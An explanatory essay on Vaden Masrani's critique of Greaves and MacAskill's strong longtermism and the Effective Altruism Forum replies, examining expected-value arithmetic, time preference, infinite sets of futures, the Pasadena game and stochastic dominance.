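# Vaden Masrani's Case Against Strong Longtermism and the Replies of Effective Altruists

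## What Masrani argued, and whether he read strong longtermism correctly

Strong longtermism is the view that, in the most important decisions people face, the best option is the one with the best effects on the very long-run future. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argued for it in a 2019 draft paper. In December 2020 Vaden Masrani, then a graduate student in machine learning at the University of British Columbia, attacked the paper in an essay he posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for ways to do the most good. His collaborator Ben Chugg followed with a companion post on 26 December. Masrani answered his critics on 15 February and 1 March 2021, a Forum user called MichaelA reviewed the essay on 3 May, and Masrani closed the series on 22 July.

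The dispute is about how people should reason about uncertain outcomes. The expected value of an act is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of saving 50 lives has an expected value of 5 lives. A credence is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how strongly a person believes something. Bayesian epistemology is the view that rational belief consists of credences that obey the laws of probability, and that a rational person updates them on evidence. Masrani (2020) blames this view for the whole strong longtermist position. He says it turns important questions into calculations in which people multiply powers of ten and then marvel at the answer.

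### Shivani's $10,000

The calculations he has in mind come from *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a donor, Shivani, who has $10,000 and wants to improve the world as much as she can, with no attachment to any cause. They assume that at least 10¹⁵ (a quadrillion) people are still to come, in expectation. A 1 per cent chance that civilisation lasts another billion years (ten million centuries), with 10 billion people a century, would give that figure.

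Suppose that $1 billion of well-chosen grants would lower the probability of an existential catastrophe from artificial intelligence by 0.001 per cent, or one part in 100,000. With 10¹⁵ lives at stake, that would save ten billion lives in expectation. Shivani's $10,000 is one part in 100,000 of the billion dollars, so if the effect scales with the money, she saves 100,000 lives in expectation.

In their other example, Shivani gives a world government a 1 per cent chance of arising within a century. She assumes that a billion dollars spent on lowering the risk of great-power war and studying how such institutions should work would raise the well-being of an average life under that government by 0.1 per cent, with a 0.1 per cent chance that the improvement lasts until civilisation ends. The expected benefit of her $10,000 is then equivalent to saving 100 lives. The same money would save about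 three lives if given to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets and saves a life for about $3,500.

Masrani quotes the world-government passage but adds in square brackets that the money goes to "preventing world domination by a repressive global political regime". In the original, the money goes to making a world government better to live under, if one comes. This mistake doesn't change the arithmetic, but it makes the example sound more sensational than it is.

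He also remarks in a footnote that Shivani could have left her money with the malaria charity if the authors had assumed "a mere ten trillion people". Rerunning the calculations with 10¹³ lives shows that this holds for world government but not for AI safety.

| Use of $10,000 | Lives saved, if 10¹⁵ are to come | Lives saved, if 10¹³ are to come | Future lives needed to match bednets |
|---|---|---|---|
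| AI safety | 100,000 | 1,000 | about 29 billion |
| A better world government | 100 | 1 | about 29 trillion |
| Bednets | about 3 | about 3 | – |

To reverse the AI result this way, Masrani would have to reduce the expected future to about three centuries at the paper's population figure. But his main objection to the calculations is that they put invented probabilities alongside measured ones.

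Greaves and MacAskill base their case on two assumptions, that the future is vast in expectation and that consequences matter equally whenever they occur. Masrani denies the first, claiming that the expected size of the future is undefined because there are infinitely many possible futures and no privileged way to assign probabilities to them. He also denies the second, claiming that people should favour the present.

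### Ignoring the first hundred years

In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Greaves and MacAskill wrote that in evaluating actions "we can in the first instance often simply ignore" the effects of the first 100 or even 1,000 years, and that short-run effects act as little more than tie-breakers. The abstract, reproduced in the Forum post *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism” (Greaves & MacAskill)*, has the same phrase without "in the first instance". Masrani drops "often" as well. He reads strong longtermism as making the far future the only thing worth thinking about, and as letting people treat one another however they please so long as they believe they are not adding to existential risk.

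Owen Cotton-Barratt, a longtermist with a background in pure mathematics, answered Masrani in the comments on *A case against strong longtermism* (2020). He did not think Greaves and MacAskill meant that anyone can ignore the next century. He said its events matter much more for how they shape what comes after than for their intrinsic value. In his view, a world that took the long run seriously would still relieve acute suffering and improve its ability to make good decisions. The lesson he drew was "beware naive longtermism".

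Chugg objected that, whatever the authors felt, they had written the opposite. Cotton-Barratt reread the text and partly conceded, calling the passage "at least confusingly explained, and perhaps confused". The most likely meaning he could find was that one may ignore the first hundred years except for what we can learn from them about later years. He saw that this exception is larger than it looks, since nearly everything anyone can guess about the world after a century depends on guesses about the century itself.

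Cotton-Barratt had a firmer defence of the Shivani example. The paper compares the long-run effects of one act with the short-run effects of another to show which options could be best overall. Let L be the largest long-run improvement that any option offers and S the largest short-run improvement, and suppose that L is at least ten times S. An option that achieves less than nine tenths of L falls short by more than a tenth of L. It cannot make up that shortfall in the near term, where it can gain at most S, which is at most a tenth of L. So the best option overall must be among those that are nearly best for the long run. This does not show that AI safety beats bednets, because nobody has estimated the long-run effects of bednets. Cotton-Barratt thought the quoted passage could easily lead a reader to suppose that it did, which he considered a minor fault of the paper.

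That seems right about the logic, though Masrani's reading was somewhat excusable. He quotes a later passage in which Greaves and MacAskill suggest that whatever favours AI safety over poverty reduction for Shivani might also favour it for Adam, a graduate choosing between AI safety research and development economics. They evidently expected bednets to come out worse in the full comparison too.

Masrani's talk of carte blanche is harder to defend. The argument from L and S works only if the option that is best in the long run does no serious harm in the short run, and Greaves and MacAskill say they assume this of every option under consideration. But an assumption about Shivani's options doesn't forbid serious harm. Someone who ranks acts by expected value alone, and who places nearly all the value beyond the year 3000, would need a reason from some other part of morality to refuse an act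 that hurts people now for a larger expected gain later.

Chugg, in his companion post, draws a different argument from the same sentence. He expects the reply that longtermists care about the present for instrumental reasons, and answers that attention is zero-sum. People are either solving today's problems or guessing at problems centuries away, and if they are solving today's, he wonders what the label "longtermism" adds. His argument rests on the view that morality improves as people discover their errors by watching what their actions do and listening to criticism. Solutions create new problems, as cars brought car accidents and pain relief brought an opioid epidemic, and nobody before the industrial revolution could have foreseen the need for an eight-hour day. If people disregard the near term, they lose the only reliable feedback they have. Chugg suggests that if the world had adopted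 longtermism a hundred years ago, it would have ignored factory farming, HIV/AIDS and measles.

This is a strong objection to anyone who would really stop paying attention to the near term, but a weaker one to strong longtermism itself. It recommends working on present problems because doing so keeps progress going, and a strong longtermist can agree with that and protect the feedback for the sake of the future. Cotton-Barratt had made a similar concession in the thread, saying that work on futures that are hard to picture may come to nothing because it lacks feedback, while nearer problems train people's judgement.

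Attention also doesn't divide as neatly as Chugg says. He names pandemics and nuclear war among the causes that effective altruists should keep if they gave up longtermism, but both are standard longtermist causes. His example from a century ago is doubtful too, since Greaves and MacAskill say in a footnote that their thesis is less likely to hold for a donor living 100 or 1,000 years ago. But the point about money holds, because a dollar spent on AI safety can't also buy a bednet, and the donor may never learn whether that dollar did any good.

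### Preferring the present

Pure time preference means caring less about a benefit or harm only because it comes later, apart from any doubt that it will come. Greaves and MacAskill assume a rate of zero, and they say that their argument would not get off the ground without it. At 1 per cent a year, with population and well-being constant, everything after the first hundred years amounts to only about 37 per cent of all discounted well-being, even if the world never ends. (They put the later years at about one third of the first hundred; the ratio is nearer 0.58, which does not affect their point.)

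Masrani complains that Greaves and MacAskill assert a zero rate of pure time preference without arguing for it. He could have pressed this harder. They wrote that they knew of no moral philosophers and few theoretical economists who would defend a positive rate, but their footnote cites a survey of experts on discounting in which only 38 per cent endorsed a rate at or near zero.

Masrani instead observes that "tomorrow may not arrive", so the further off a benefit lies, the smaller the chance that anyone will be there to enjoy it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in the thread that Greaves and MacAskill would agree, and that this has nothing to do with *pure* time preference. He asked Masrani to imagine that a villain has hidden a bomb in a classroom, where it will kill thirty children in a year. The villain then reveals that the bomb will go off in ten years instead, again killing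 thirty children. A person with a positive rate of pure time preference should be less horrified after hearing this. At 1 per cent a year, thirty deaths postponed by nine years count about as much as twenty-seven. Thornley stipulates that the children will die in either case, so doubt about the future plays no part and the two cases differ only in the date.

Thornley added an example from Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk. At an annual discount rate of 1 per cent, a single death 6,000 years from now outweighs a billion deaths 9,000 years from now, because discounting over the 3,000 years in between reduces the weight of each death by a factor of about nine trillion.

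Ord has a separate name for what Masrani describes, "discounting for the catastrophe rate", and longtermists already do it. In the passage Masrani quotes, consequences matter equally once one controls for how predictable they are, and the figure of a quadrillion lives is based on only a 1 per cent chance that humanity lasts a billion years. A steady risk of extinction could in principle weaken the argument as much as pure time preference would. If humanity faced a 1 per cent risk every year for ever, it would last another century on average. With the population used in the paper, about ten billion people would live in that time, and Shivani's gift to AI safety would save one person, fewer than bednets would. But Masrani does not argue for a risk that high. If he did, he would be disputing how large the future is, and the people in it would still count equally.

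Masrani gives two other reasons for favouring the present. The first is that people can act only now, and good things happen because people bring them about. A commenter pointed out that this might give impartial people an instrumental reason to act as though they favoured the present, but that Masrani had not argued for this. The second comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, whom Masrani quotes as saying that our immediate duties are to the present generation and the next. A person can accept Popper's view and still think a death in ten years is as bad as a death in one.

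Chugg conceded in his companion post that the rate of pure time preference should be zero, but he thought this was beside the point. In his view, time is morally irrelevant but matters for solving problems.

### MichaelA's review

MichaelA reviewed the essay in May 2021 and concluded that Masrani had significantly misunderstood both the paper and the view. Besides the confusion over time preference, he objected that Masrani treats longtermism as a concern only with existential risk. The paper supports this objection. Greaves and MacAskill also discuss speeding up progress, funding research and saving money to spend later, and they say their thesis holds even without counting interventions that increase the number of future people. Masrani also wrote that longtermism means we should disregard the next thousand years "forever", because there will always be a next thousand years. MichaelA answered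 that a thesis about today's decisions need not hold at all times, and that longtermists mostly hope to influence the far future through events of the next thousand years, such as whether a catastrophe happens.

Masrani overstated his case once, when he said that the paper never mentions infinity. Its illustration of discounting uses an infinitely long future. But its main argument assumes a finite horizon, so the error does little to weaken his case.

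Some of the review concerns manner. Masrani had compared the paper's technical vocabulary to the political euphemisms that George Orwell attacked, and MichaelA thought this uncharitable to a formal paper for academics. He found much of the essay's phrasing loaded. (Masrani had said in a footnote that he intended no attack on the authors' characters.)

Another commenter replied that MichaelA had answered the tone and missed the substance. The commenter argued that if the near term matters only through its effect on the long term, people can justify present harm by promising future benefit, as economic planners did in the twentieth century when they damaged communities for growth that never came. MichaelA largely accepted this. He said he would mostly "bite the bullet", that people should stay alert to such reasoning, and that Greaves and MacAskill could have chosen some phrases more carefully.

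Masrani replied briefly that he did not have time to address most of the points, but that his central point was that longtermism makes present suffering inconsequential in the grand scheme of things. This was why he had ended with a passage from Popper. MichaelA responded that the passage seemed to be about duties, not consequences. Popper also says there that we should never balance one person's misery against another's happiness, and MichaelA thought that if this ruled out longtermism, it would also rule out the priorities of GiveWell, the charity evaluator whose work Masrani admires.

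MichaelA was mostly right about what the paper says, but the corrections don't refute Masrani's central point. When a calculation has 100,000 lives on one side and three on the other, the three hardly affect the decision, whatever anyone feels about them.

### The revised paper

Greaves and MacAskill soon revised *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). In the June version, they removed the sentence about ignoring the first hundred or thousand years from the introduction, along with the reference to tie-breakers. Their new definition covers only the most important decisions facing people today. They claim that in those decisions, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future and delivers much larger benefits there than in the near future. They add that the claim is comparative, and that they do not think near-future benefits "small in any absolute sense".

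Other changes are relevant to the complaints in the thread. The central premise now concerns far-future benefits that people can obtain "without net near-future harm". Greaves and MacAskill say that they have left out the long-run effects of bednets, and that their argument doesn't rule out that bednets might be the best way to help the far future, though they think this is unlikely. Cotton-Barratt had read the Shivani example this way, and the paper now includes that reading.

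They raise their main estimate to 10²⁴ future lives, but they also test the argument on smaller futures, including one of 10¹⁴ lives, a tenth of the 2019 figure. On that smaller estimate, giving $100 to AI safety still does as much good as saving 100 lives, compared with 0.025 lives for bednets. But the same $100 does less good than bednets if it goes to pandemic preparedness (0.02 lives) or further asteroid detection (0.00003 lives). Masrani's footnote therefore pointed to a real weakness in the case for some longtermist causes, though not for AI safety, which has the largest estimated benefit.

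Masrani had posted his essay hoping that Greaves and MacAskill would respond. Their revision has a passage on arbitrary probabilities that comes close to his complaint about invented numbers, but they do not mention him in it. The Global Priorities Institute (2021), which published the paper, does not mention him in its summary of the main changes either. The summary lists a new definition, more detail on existential risk, and new sections on tiny probabilities and on our ignorance of the far future. Oxford University Press published the paper in 2025 as a chapter in a collection on longtermism.

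Some effective altruists wanted a larger concession than new wording. In *Towards a Weaker Longtermism* (2021), David Manheim proposed that people divide value between the near term and the long term. He argued that under strong longtermism, there is a clear case for any measure that reduces existential risk in expectation, and opponents can reply only that it would increase the risk. Under a weaker form, people can ask whether the long-term gain is worth the near-term loss. This would address Masrani's central complaint without requiring an argument about infinite sets or credences. But as Manheim's own account shows, the premise that future lives are equally valuable, with no discount, seems to lead directly to the strong conclusion, so anyone who wants the weaker view has to explain where that inference goes wrong.

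## Is the expected size of the future undefined?

Manheim's weaker longtermism does not change the assumption that the future is vast in expectation. Masrani rejects that assumption because he thinks the future's expected size is undefined. He told Cotton-Barratt in the comments that Shivani is in effect comparing three lives with NaN, the "not a number" value a computer returns for an impossible calculation.

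### Shouted numbers and coloured balls

Masrani argues that there are infinitely many possible futures, even if the universe will one day end. Someone might shout "1", or "2", or any other natural number, and each shout belongs to a different possible future. Since there is no largest natural number, there is no limit to the number of these futures.

Masrani then asks what share of an infinite collection has some property. In an endless row of balls that alternate between white and black, half seem to be black. But the same balls can be rearranged so that two black ones follow every white one, since the black balls never run out, and then two thirds seem to be black. Other rearrangements raise the share to 4/5, 5/6 and beyond. If the black balls stand for futures in which a catastrophe has wiped out humanity, the probability of extinction appears to depend on the order in which someone lists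 the futures. Masrani, who adapted the example from the physicist David Deutsch, concludes that the probability of drawing a black ball is meaningless here, because counting gives infinity divided by infinity.

Masrani knows that people often apply probabilities to infinite sets, such as the set of points between 0 and 1. He says those sets have a measure, a non-arbitrary way of relating the parts to the whole, but the set of possible futures does not. Without a measure, probabilities are undefined, and so is the expected value.

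### What exactly is missing

A probability measure is a rule that assigns consistent probabilities to sets of outcomes, with probability 1 for the set of all outcomes. When Masrani writes that we do not have one for possible futures, he could mean that no such rule exists, or that many exist and nobody has good grounds for choosing among them. Separately, the expected value may diverge even after someone settles on a measure. The commenters argued about all three issues, often at once.

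A measure does exist. One example gives the future in which someone shouts *n* a probability of 2⁻ⁿ, so "1" gets a half, "2" a quarter, "3" an eighth, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1. The probability of any set of futures is the sum of the probabilities of its members, so the chance that the number is even is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. If we colour the even-numbered futures black and shuffle all the futures as Masrani shuffles the balls, the chance of black is still 1/3, because each future keeps its probability and positive numbers have the same sum in any order. An expected value can exist too. If the future in which someone shouts *n* contains *n* billion people, the expected population is 2 billion.

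The example of the balls does rule out a probability measure that treats all the futures alike. If every future had the same positive probability, the total would be infinite, and if each had probability zero, the total would be zero. A commenter on Masrani's essay made the related point that every non-empty set has some probability measure. One can prove that none exists only by requiring the measure to have extra properties, and the commenter saw no obvious reason to require them.

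Chugg had said that the set of futures lacks the structure for a well-defined measure, and he challenged Cotton-Barratt to write one down. Max Daniel, another defender of longtermism in the thread, replied that unmeasurable sets arise only within uncountable sets, which are larger than the set of natural numbers, and that even there they are too strange to draw. The shouted numbers are countable, so they pose no such problem. Whether unmeasurable sets of real numbers exist at all depends on which axioms one adopts, including the axiom of choice. Daniel said he would be annoyed to get a letter from the distant past explaining that people had considered helping him but couldn't decide whether to accept that axiom.

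Divergence is a more serious worry. If the probabilities stay the same but the future in which someone shouts *n* contains 2ⁿ people, each future adds 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected population, and the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … grows without limit. This is the St. Petersburg game, introduced by Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1713, in which a player wins 2ⁿ dollars if a coin first lands heads on toss *n*. Every payoff is finite, but the expected value is infinite because the payoffs grow as fast as the probabilities shrink. *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that by expected value no finite fee is too high, even though the player has an even chance of winning no more than $2.

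So having infinitely many possible futures is neither sufficient nor necessary to make an expected value undefined. A commenter on Masrani's *Proving too much* (2021), his first long reply to the Forum, pointed out that two futures are enough if one is infinitely good and the other infinitely bad, since infinity minus infinity is undefined.

A Forum user called Flodorner asked Masrani whether he meant that no measure exists or that we have no way of choosing the right one. "Yup, the latter," Masrani replied. He said that only data can settle the choice, because we can fit a measure to data and use data to show that it is wrong.

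Flodorner had already observed that finite sets raise the same problem, and Daniel developed the point. A coin has two outcomes but infinitely many possible measures, one for every degree of bias. People might settle on 60 per cent for heads after watching the coin being tossed or seeing how it was made. A radioactive atom could decay at any of infinitely many moments, yet there are still good reasons to use the exponential distribution. In both cases the choice of measure depends on the evidence, not on the number of outcomes.

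If Masrani's complaint is that no data favour one measure of the far future over another, he no longer needs the examples of the shouted numbers and the balls. The complaint would be just as serious if there were only two possible futures.

People with several rival measures can also still choose between acts. One commenter cited a rule from the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, which is to calculate each act's expected value under every measure and choose the act whose lowest expected value is highest. The commenter expected this rule to lead to a longtermism focused on averting long-term suffering.

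### Party guests and dice

Most of the critics said that the argument, if sound, would also prove something plainly false. Daniel, for example, was expecting guests at a Christmas party the next day. His housemate could walk in at any minute and shout any natural number, so there are infinitely many possible futures even for a world that ends in two weeks. By Masrani's reasoning, Daniel could not assign probabilities to the number of guests.

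The obvious defence is that the shouting doesn't matter, because planning a party requires probabilities only for the number of guests, and each number covers a huge set of futures that differ in other respects. Daniel accepted this defence and said that longtermists can use it too, since the number of people alive in a trillion years is also a natural number. Sensible probabilities for that number may be harder to find, perhaps prohibitively so, but he thought this was an empirical question that can't be settled by a theorem about infinite sets.

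Daniel's reply refutes the idea that nobody can have probabilities about the future, but it does not guarantee a finite expected value. A flat can hold only a limited number of people, so the expected number of guests is finite whatever the probabilities are, but nobody can be certain that a similar limit applies to the number of people who will ever live.

Thornley made the same objection with dice. Someone who wins a prize if a die lands on 1 should choose a six-sided die over a twenty-sided one, even though people might shout all sorts of things while it is in the air. If the probability of rolling a 1 were undefined for both dice, there would be no reason to prefer the six-sided one. A commenter sympathetic to Masrani replied that a die has six outcomes whatever anyone shouts, but nobody can list all possible futures. Thornley answered that longtermists don't need such a list. To put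 a lower bound on the expected value of reducing existential risk, they need only two outcomes: humanity goes extinct before 2100, or it does not.

Two outcomes are enough for the probabilities, but calculating an expected value also requires an estimate of how good survival would be, averaged over everything that might happen after 2100. If every life is worth living, Thornley can get his lower bound by counting only the first quadrillion people. If some long futures are terrible, ignoring what comes later could make the estimate too high.

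### Whether a finite universe would help

Cotton-Barratt thought the argument proved both too much and too little. It seemed to rule out using expected values where people already use them successfully, as with seatbelts, where the probabilities are small, or in financial trading, where they are subjective. Yet the technical problem would vanish if everyone were certain that the universe is finite and will last a finite time, and Cotton-Barratt didn't think Masrani should drop his complaints in that case.

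Chugg replied that the size of the universe was irrelevant. Cotton-Barratt disagreed, arguing that if time passes in discrete steps and the particles can be arranged in only finitely many ways at each step, then there are finitely many possible futures. He couldn't list them himself, but he said someone could in principle. A commenter named Isaac added that the universe would end before anyone could finish shouting most natural numbers.

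Masrani thought Isaac had misunderstood. The numbers are alternative possibilities, so nobody has to shout them all in turn, just as a forecaster who lists rain, snow and hail for tomorrow doesn't expect all three. He said that one first lists the possibilities, then brings in physics by giving the impossible ones a probability of zero. For example, a forecaster could list rain, snow, hail and a rain of frogs, and assign them probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.

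Another commenter understood Isaac's point that nobody in a finite universe could shout a large enough number, because pronouncing it would take longer than the universe lasts. Masrani's own procedure therefore assigns zero to all but finitely many of his futures, as it does to the frogs, so the expected value is a finite sum. Isaac and Cotton-Barratt were right about this.

Masrani had a stronger point when he said that nobody can be certain about the size of the universe. The question came up again in July 2021, when a reader commenting on his *A Sequence Against Strong Longtermism* (2021) asked whether he was assuming that physics is continuous. Another reader answered that there is no consensus on this, and that a good Bayesian should give continuity some credence. The discussion produced a better version of the argument: there is a small chance that the universe is infinite, Bayesians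 who judge acts by their consequences have to include that chance, and their decision theory may then break down. This version doesn't rely on the example of shouted numbers, and it is a problem for everyone who tries to maximise expected total value, including people who do so by buying bednets.

Cotton-Barratt had conceded at the start that the expectation of the future is undefined, and that nobody has worked out exactly when expected values apply. But bednets also have long-run effects, so if one side of Shivani's comparison is undefined, both are. He did not want longtermists to make decisions by literally calculating the expected number of future lives. He defended expected value as a tool that is useful on many scales, and he thought the case for caring about the long run would survive an artificial cap on the size of the future. Greaves and MacAskill's quadrillion does not depend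 on an unlimited future, since one scenario that stops after a billion years is enough to produce it.

### The Pasadena game

Masrani replied in February 2021. In the version on his blog, *A response to the EA forum (part 2/4)* (2021), he defends his example of the shouted numbers and cites MacAskill and E. T. Jaynes in support. MacAskill had said in an interview that infinite amounts of rightness and wrongness break expected utility theory, the standard theory that rational people choose whatever has the highest expected value in their own judgment. Jaynes, a leading Bayesian, had warned that using infinite sets carelessly leads to paradoxes. Jaynes gives Masrani less support than this warning suggests, though, because he allowed infinite sets that arise as well-behaved limits of finite ones, and the probabilities 2⁻ⁿ are such a limit.

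Masrani also admits to changing his argument after discovering that expected utility theory has its own undefined expectations, known as expectation gaps. His main example is the Pasadena game, which the philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek devised in 2004. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes *n* tosses, the player wins 2ⁿ/*n* units of value if *n* is odd and loses that amount if *n* is even.

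| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
| Payoff | 2 | −2 | 8/3 | −4 | 32/5 |
| Probability × payoff | 1 | −1/2 | 1/3 | −1/4 | 1/5 |

The bottom row, added from left to right, approaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. If each positive term comes before two negative ones, as in 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …, the same numbers add up to half as much. The positive terms alone sum to infinity and the negative terms alone to minus infinity, so one can reach any total by choosing when to add terms of each kind. Nover and Hájek imagine the payoffs written on a stack of cards that somebody drops and picks up in a different order. The game is still the same, so no order is more correct than the others, and the game has no expected value.

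In the Pasadena game, reordering the terms changes their sum, which is the kind of problem Masrani had wanted his example of the balls to show. But the probabilities are the same 2⁻ⁿ as before, and nobody disputes them. The game has a well-defined measure but no expected value. Masrani had told Flodorner that his difficulty was choosing a measure, so the example, though good, supports a different argument.

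One undefined expected value can make others undefined. Suppose that a person choosing between pizza and Chinese food gives some minute probability to playing the Pasadena game after the pizza. The expected value of the pizza then includes an undefined term, so it is undefined too. The same can happen to the Chinese food, which leaves the person with no expected values to compare. Setting the probability of playing the game to zero would avoid this, but Bayesians are reluctant to assign zero to anything that could conceivably happen.

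Masrani quotes the pizza example from *Making Ado Without Expectations* (2016), which he credits to Mark Colyvan alone. Colyvan wrote the paper with Hájek as a response to the philosopher Paul Bartha. Hájek had helped to invent the Pasadena game, and had published the pizza example with Michael Smithson in 2012.

If contagion is a reason to give up on expected values for the far future, it is equally a reason to give up on them for everyday choices, such as what to eat for dinner. A commenter on Masrani's post saw no reason to think that Pasadena games will be more likely in a thousand years than they are today.

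### Probability as a tool

Masrani agrees that people can choose dinner and talk sensibly about dice and party guests. He explains this with an instrumentalist view of probability, in which probabilities are modelling tools that people use where they help and drop where they don't. He illustrates the view with three versions of the claim about the future. The first is that the future is vast in expectation. The second is that a rational agent with our evidence should believe this. The third, the instrumentalist version, is only that assuming it is useful for some particular goal.

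On this view, people give each face of a die a probability of 1/6 because this is useful, and they may choose other numbers if the die lands in sand. They can leave out the Pasadena game because including it would not help. Masrani thinks expectation gaps refute only the Bayesian demand for a credence in everything, since that demand requires a credence in playing the Pasadena game.

He saw that longtermists could also say it is useful to ignore the Pasadena game and assume some measure over possible futures, and then go back to maximising expected value. He calls this "a perfectly legitimate response", but adds that they must then show why their assumptions are better than anyone else's, using either data or a physical theory such as statistical mechanics. He thinks longtermists avoid data, and that no such theory of human history is possible because nobody can predict the growth of knowledge.

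After this concession, the infinite futures and the Pasadena game are problems only for someone who believes both that rationality requires assigning a credence to every possibility and that people must always maximise expected value. Masrani's case against longtermists who treat probability as a tool depends entirely on his claims about data and prediction.

The instrumentalist view lends those claims some support. Someone who assigns 1/6 to each face of a die can roll it a thousand times and revise the figure if it works badly, but nobody can test an assumption about the next billion years that way. However, the same standard is also a problem for the case for bednets. A donor who chooses them for the three lives they save soon has to assume that their later effects are small or cancel out, and there are no data for that either. One commenter pointed out that Greaves and MacAskill had already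 said that charity evaluators such as GiveWell assume this problem away, and that Masrani had not addressed it.

### Choosing without an expected value

Decision theorists had worked on expectation gaps for years before Masrani wrote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Colyvan suggested in 2006 that we accept that the Pasadena game has no expected value, but expected value would then apply to almost no decisions because of contagion. Kenny Easwaran proposed in 2008 that the game is worth about 0.69, because a player who commits in advance to enough rounds can be almost sure of an average close to that. In *Expectations and choiceworthiness* (2011), Alexander used a modified game to argue that such an average may be a very poor guide to the value of playing once.

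Colyvan also proposed subtracting one gamble's payoffs from the other's, outcome by outcome, and taking the expected value of the difference. The Altadena game pays one unit more than the Pasadena game whatever the coin does, so it is better by exactly one unit under this method. The method fails when one gamble is infinitely better in one outcome and infinitely worse in another. Colyvan and Hájek concluded that neither this theory nor Bartha's rival theory solves all the problems.

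In the original thread, Cotton-Barratt had recommended using stochastic dominance instead. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of payoff, and a better chance of reaching some level. This comparison doesn't require calculating an infinite sum, which could diverge. For example, Altadena dominates Pasadena. Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) argues that rational choice requires only rejecting dominated options.

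This looks far too weak, since it seems to permit any attitude to risk. Tarsney replies with an example in which Methuselah, the only conscious being in the universe, must choose between 100 years of happy life for certain and a one-in-ten chance of 1,500 years. Neither option dominates. Tarsney then adds a box that will give Methuselah a random number of further years, happy or unhappy, drawn from a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 10,000, a bell-shaped curve with tails so heavy that it has no expected value. Now the gamble dominates, because it gives Methuselah a better chance of reaching any total he hopes for. He has a decisive reason to choose it even though both options have undefined expected values. Tarsney argues that anyone who cares about the total value in the universe is in a similar position, because they are very unsure how much value there is elsewhere.

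The same method gives longtermists less support than they might want, because an option is less likely to dominate when its advantage depends on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. Shivani's $10,000, if given to AI safety, lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe by one in ten billion. Suppose her uncertainty about the rest of the universe follows a Cauchy distribution with a scale of a billion lives, Tarsney's conservative minimum. Saving three lives for certain with bednets then raises her chance of reaching a middling total by nearly ten in ten billion, while giving to AI safety cannot raise her chance of reaching any total by more than one in ten billion. Neither option dominates, so she may choose bednets. If she is more uncertain, with a scale of a trillion lives, AI safety does dominate and she may not choose bednets.

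In *Infinite Ethics 101*, Sempere (2022) calls it absurd to replace expected value altogether and prefers to keep dominance as a backup for cases where expected value fails. A commenter had suggested the same thing to Masrani in July 2021, adding that if two choices both lead to the same Pasadena-like game, we should ignore the game and compare what happens before it. This works only if the undefined part is the same for both choices. A commenter on *Proving too much* thought that it usually would not be, because of complex cluelessness, Greaves's term for having reasons on both sides about an act's long-run effects and no principled way to weigh them. This objection seems to me stronger than anything in the argument from shouted numbers, and it doesn't depend on infinity.

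Dominance also has technical problems. Russell's *Fixing Stochastic Dominance* gives counterexamples to the usual formulation when values are infinite or impossible to compare. Tarsney hoped to use dominance in such cases, among others, and Russell still thinks the idea behind it is a good one. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) instead criticizes the preferences that lead to the St. Petersburg paradox. People with these preferences cannot assign the gamble any value that an outcome could have, and they violate an infinite version of a standard principle of rational choice.

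One way to avoid such preferences is to put a ceiling on how good or bad an outcome can be. Every gamble then has a finite expected value, however many futures there are. But extra lives must count for less and less as the total approaches the ceiling. A donor who accepts a ceiling can therefore no longer assume that saving a quadrillion lives is a quadrillion times as good as saving one life.

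## Must a rational person assign probabilities to the far future?

A ceiling on value would make every expected value finite, but a donor would still have to supply the probabilities. Masrani and Chugg think nobody has probabilities for the far future that are worth using. Masrani spent the middle two of his four essays attacking Bayesian epistemology, and in his closing post he called it "the iceberg-like structure keeping longtermism afloat".

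### Who has the bigger number

Both critics complain that Greaves and MacAskill compare invented probabilities with measured ones. GiveWell bases its bednet estimates on data that other researchers can dispute and improve, but nobody has data on how much $1 billion of grants would lower the risk of an AI catastrophe. In the comments on his first essay, Masrani proposed that people compare subjective probabilities only with each other, and said he would be much more sympathetic to longtermists who did so.

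In his companion post, *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress* (2020), Chugg adds that longtermists can always adjust their inputs until they win. Let N be the expected number of future lives and d the amount by which spending $1 billion lowers the probability of extinction. If the effect scales with the money, $10,000 saves N × d / 100,000 lives. With 10¹⁵ future lives and a d of 3 in 10 billion, that is three lives, the same number that $10,000 spent on bednets saves. Greaves and MacAskill assume a d about 33,000 times larger.

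Chugg points out that if d were only 0.00001 per cent, AI safety would still be "more than twice as effective" as bednets. He understates his case, since $10,000 would then save 1,000 lives, over 300 times as many as bednets would. If a critic thinks even 3 in 10 billion is too high, a longtermist can assume a larger population.

| Expected future lives | Cut in extinction risk per $1 billion that matches bednets |
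|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 3 in 10¹⁰ |
| 10²⁴ | 3 in 10¹⁹ |
| 10⁶⁴ | 3 in 10⁵⁹ |

Chugg takes the last population figure from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. It is only a possible size for the future population, so a careful longtermist would multiply it by the chance of reaching it. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance would leave 10⁵² expected lives.

Several commenters replied that evidence constrains these numbers. If space colonisation turned out to be impossible, for example, the largest estimates would fall sharply. One suggested that astronomers might find a "great filter", something that destroys nearly all civilisations before they spread. Chugg answered that a Bayesian would give the filter a probability and still expect a vast future. He was right, because being 99 per cent sure of the filter only reduces 10²⁴ expected lives to 10²². But he conceded that the estimates are falsifiable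 in principle, and said "easily varied" was a better description. When Greaves and MacAskill tried a smaller population in their revised paper, two of their own longtermist causes did worse than bednets.

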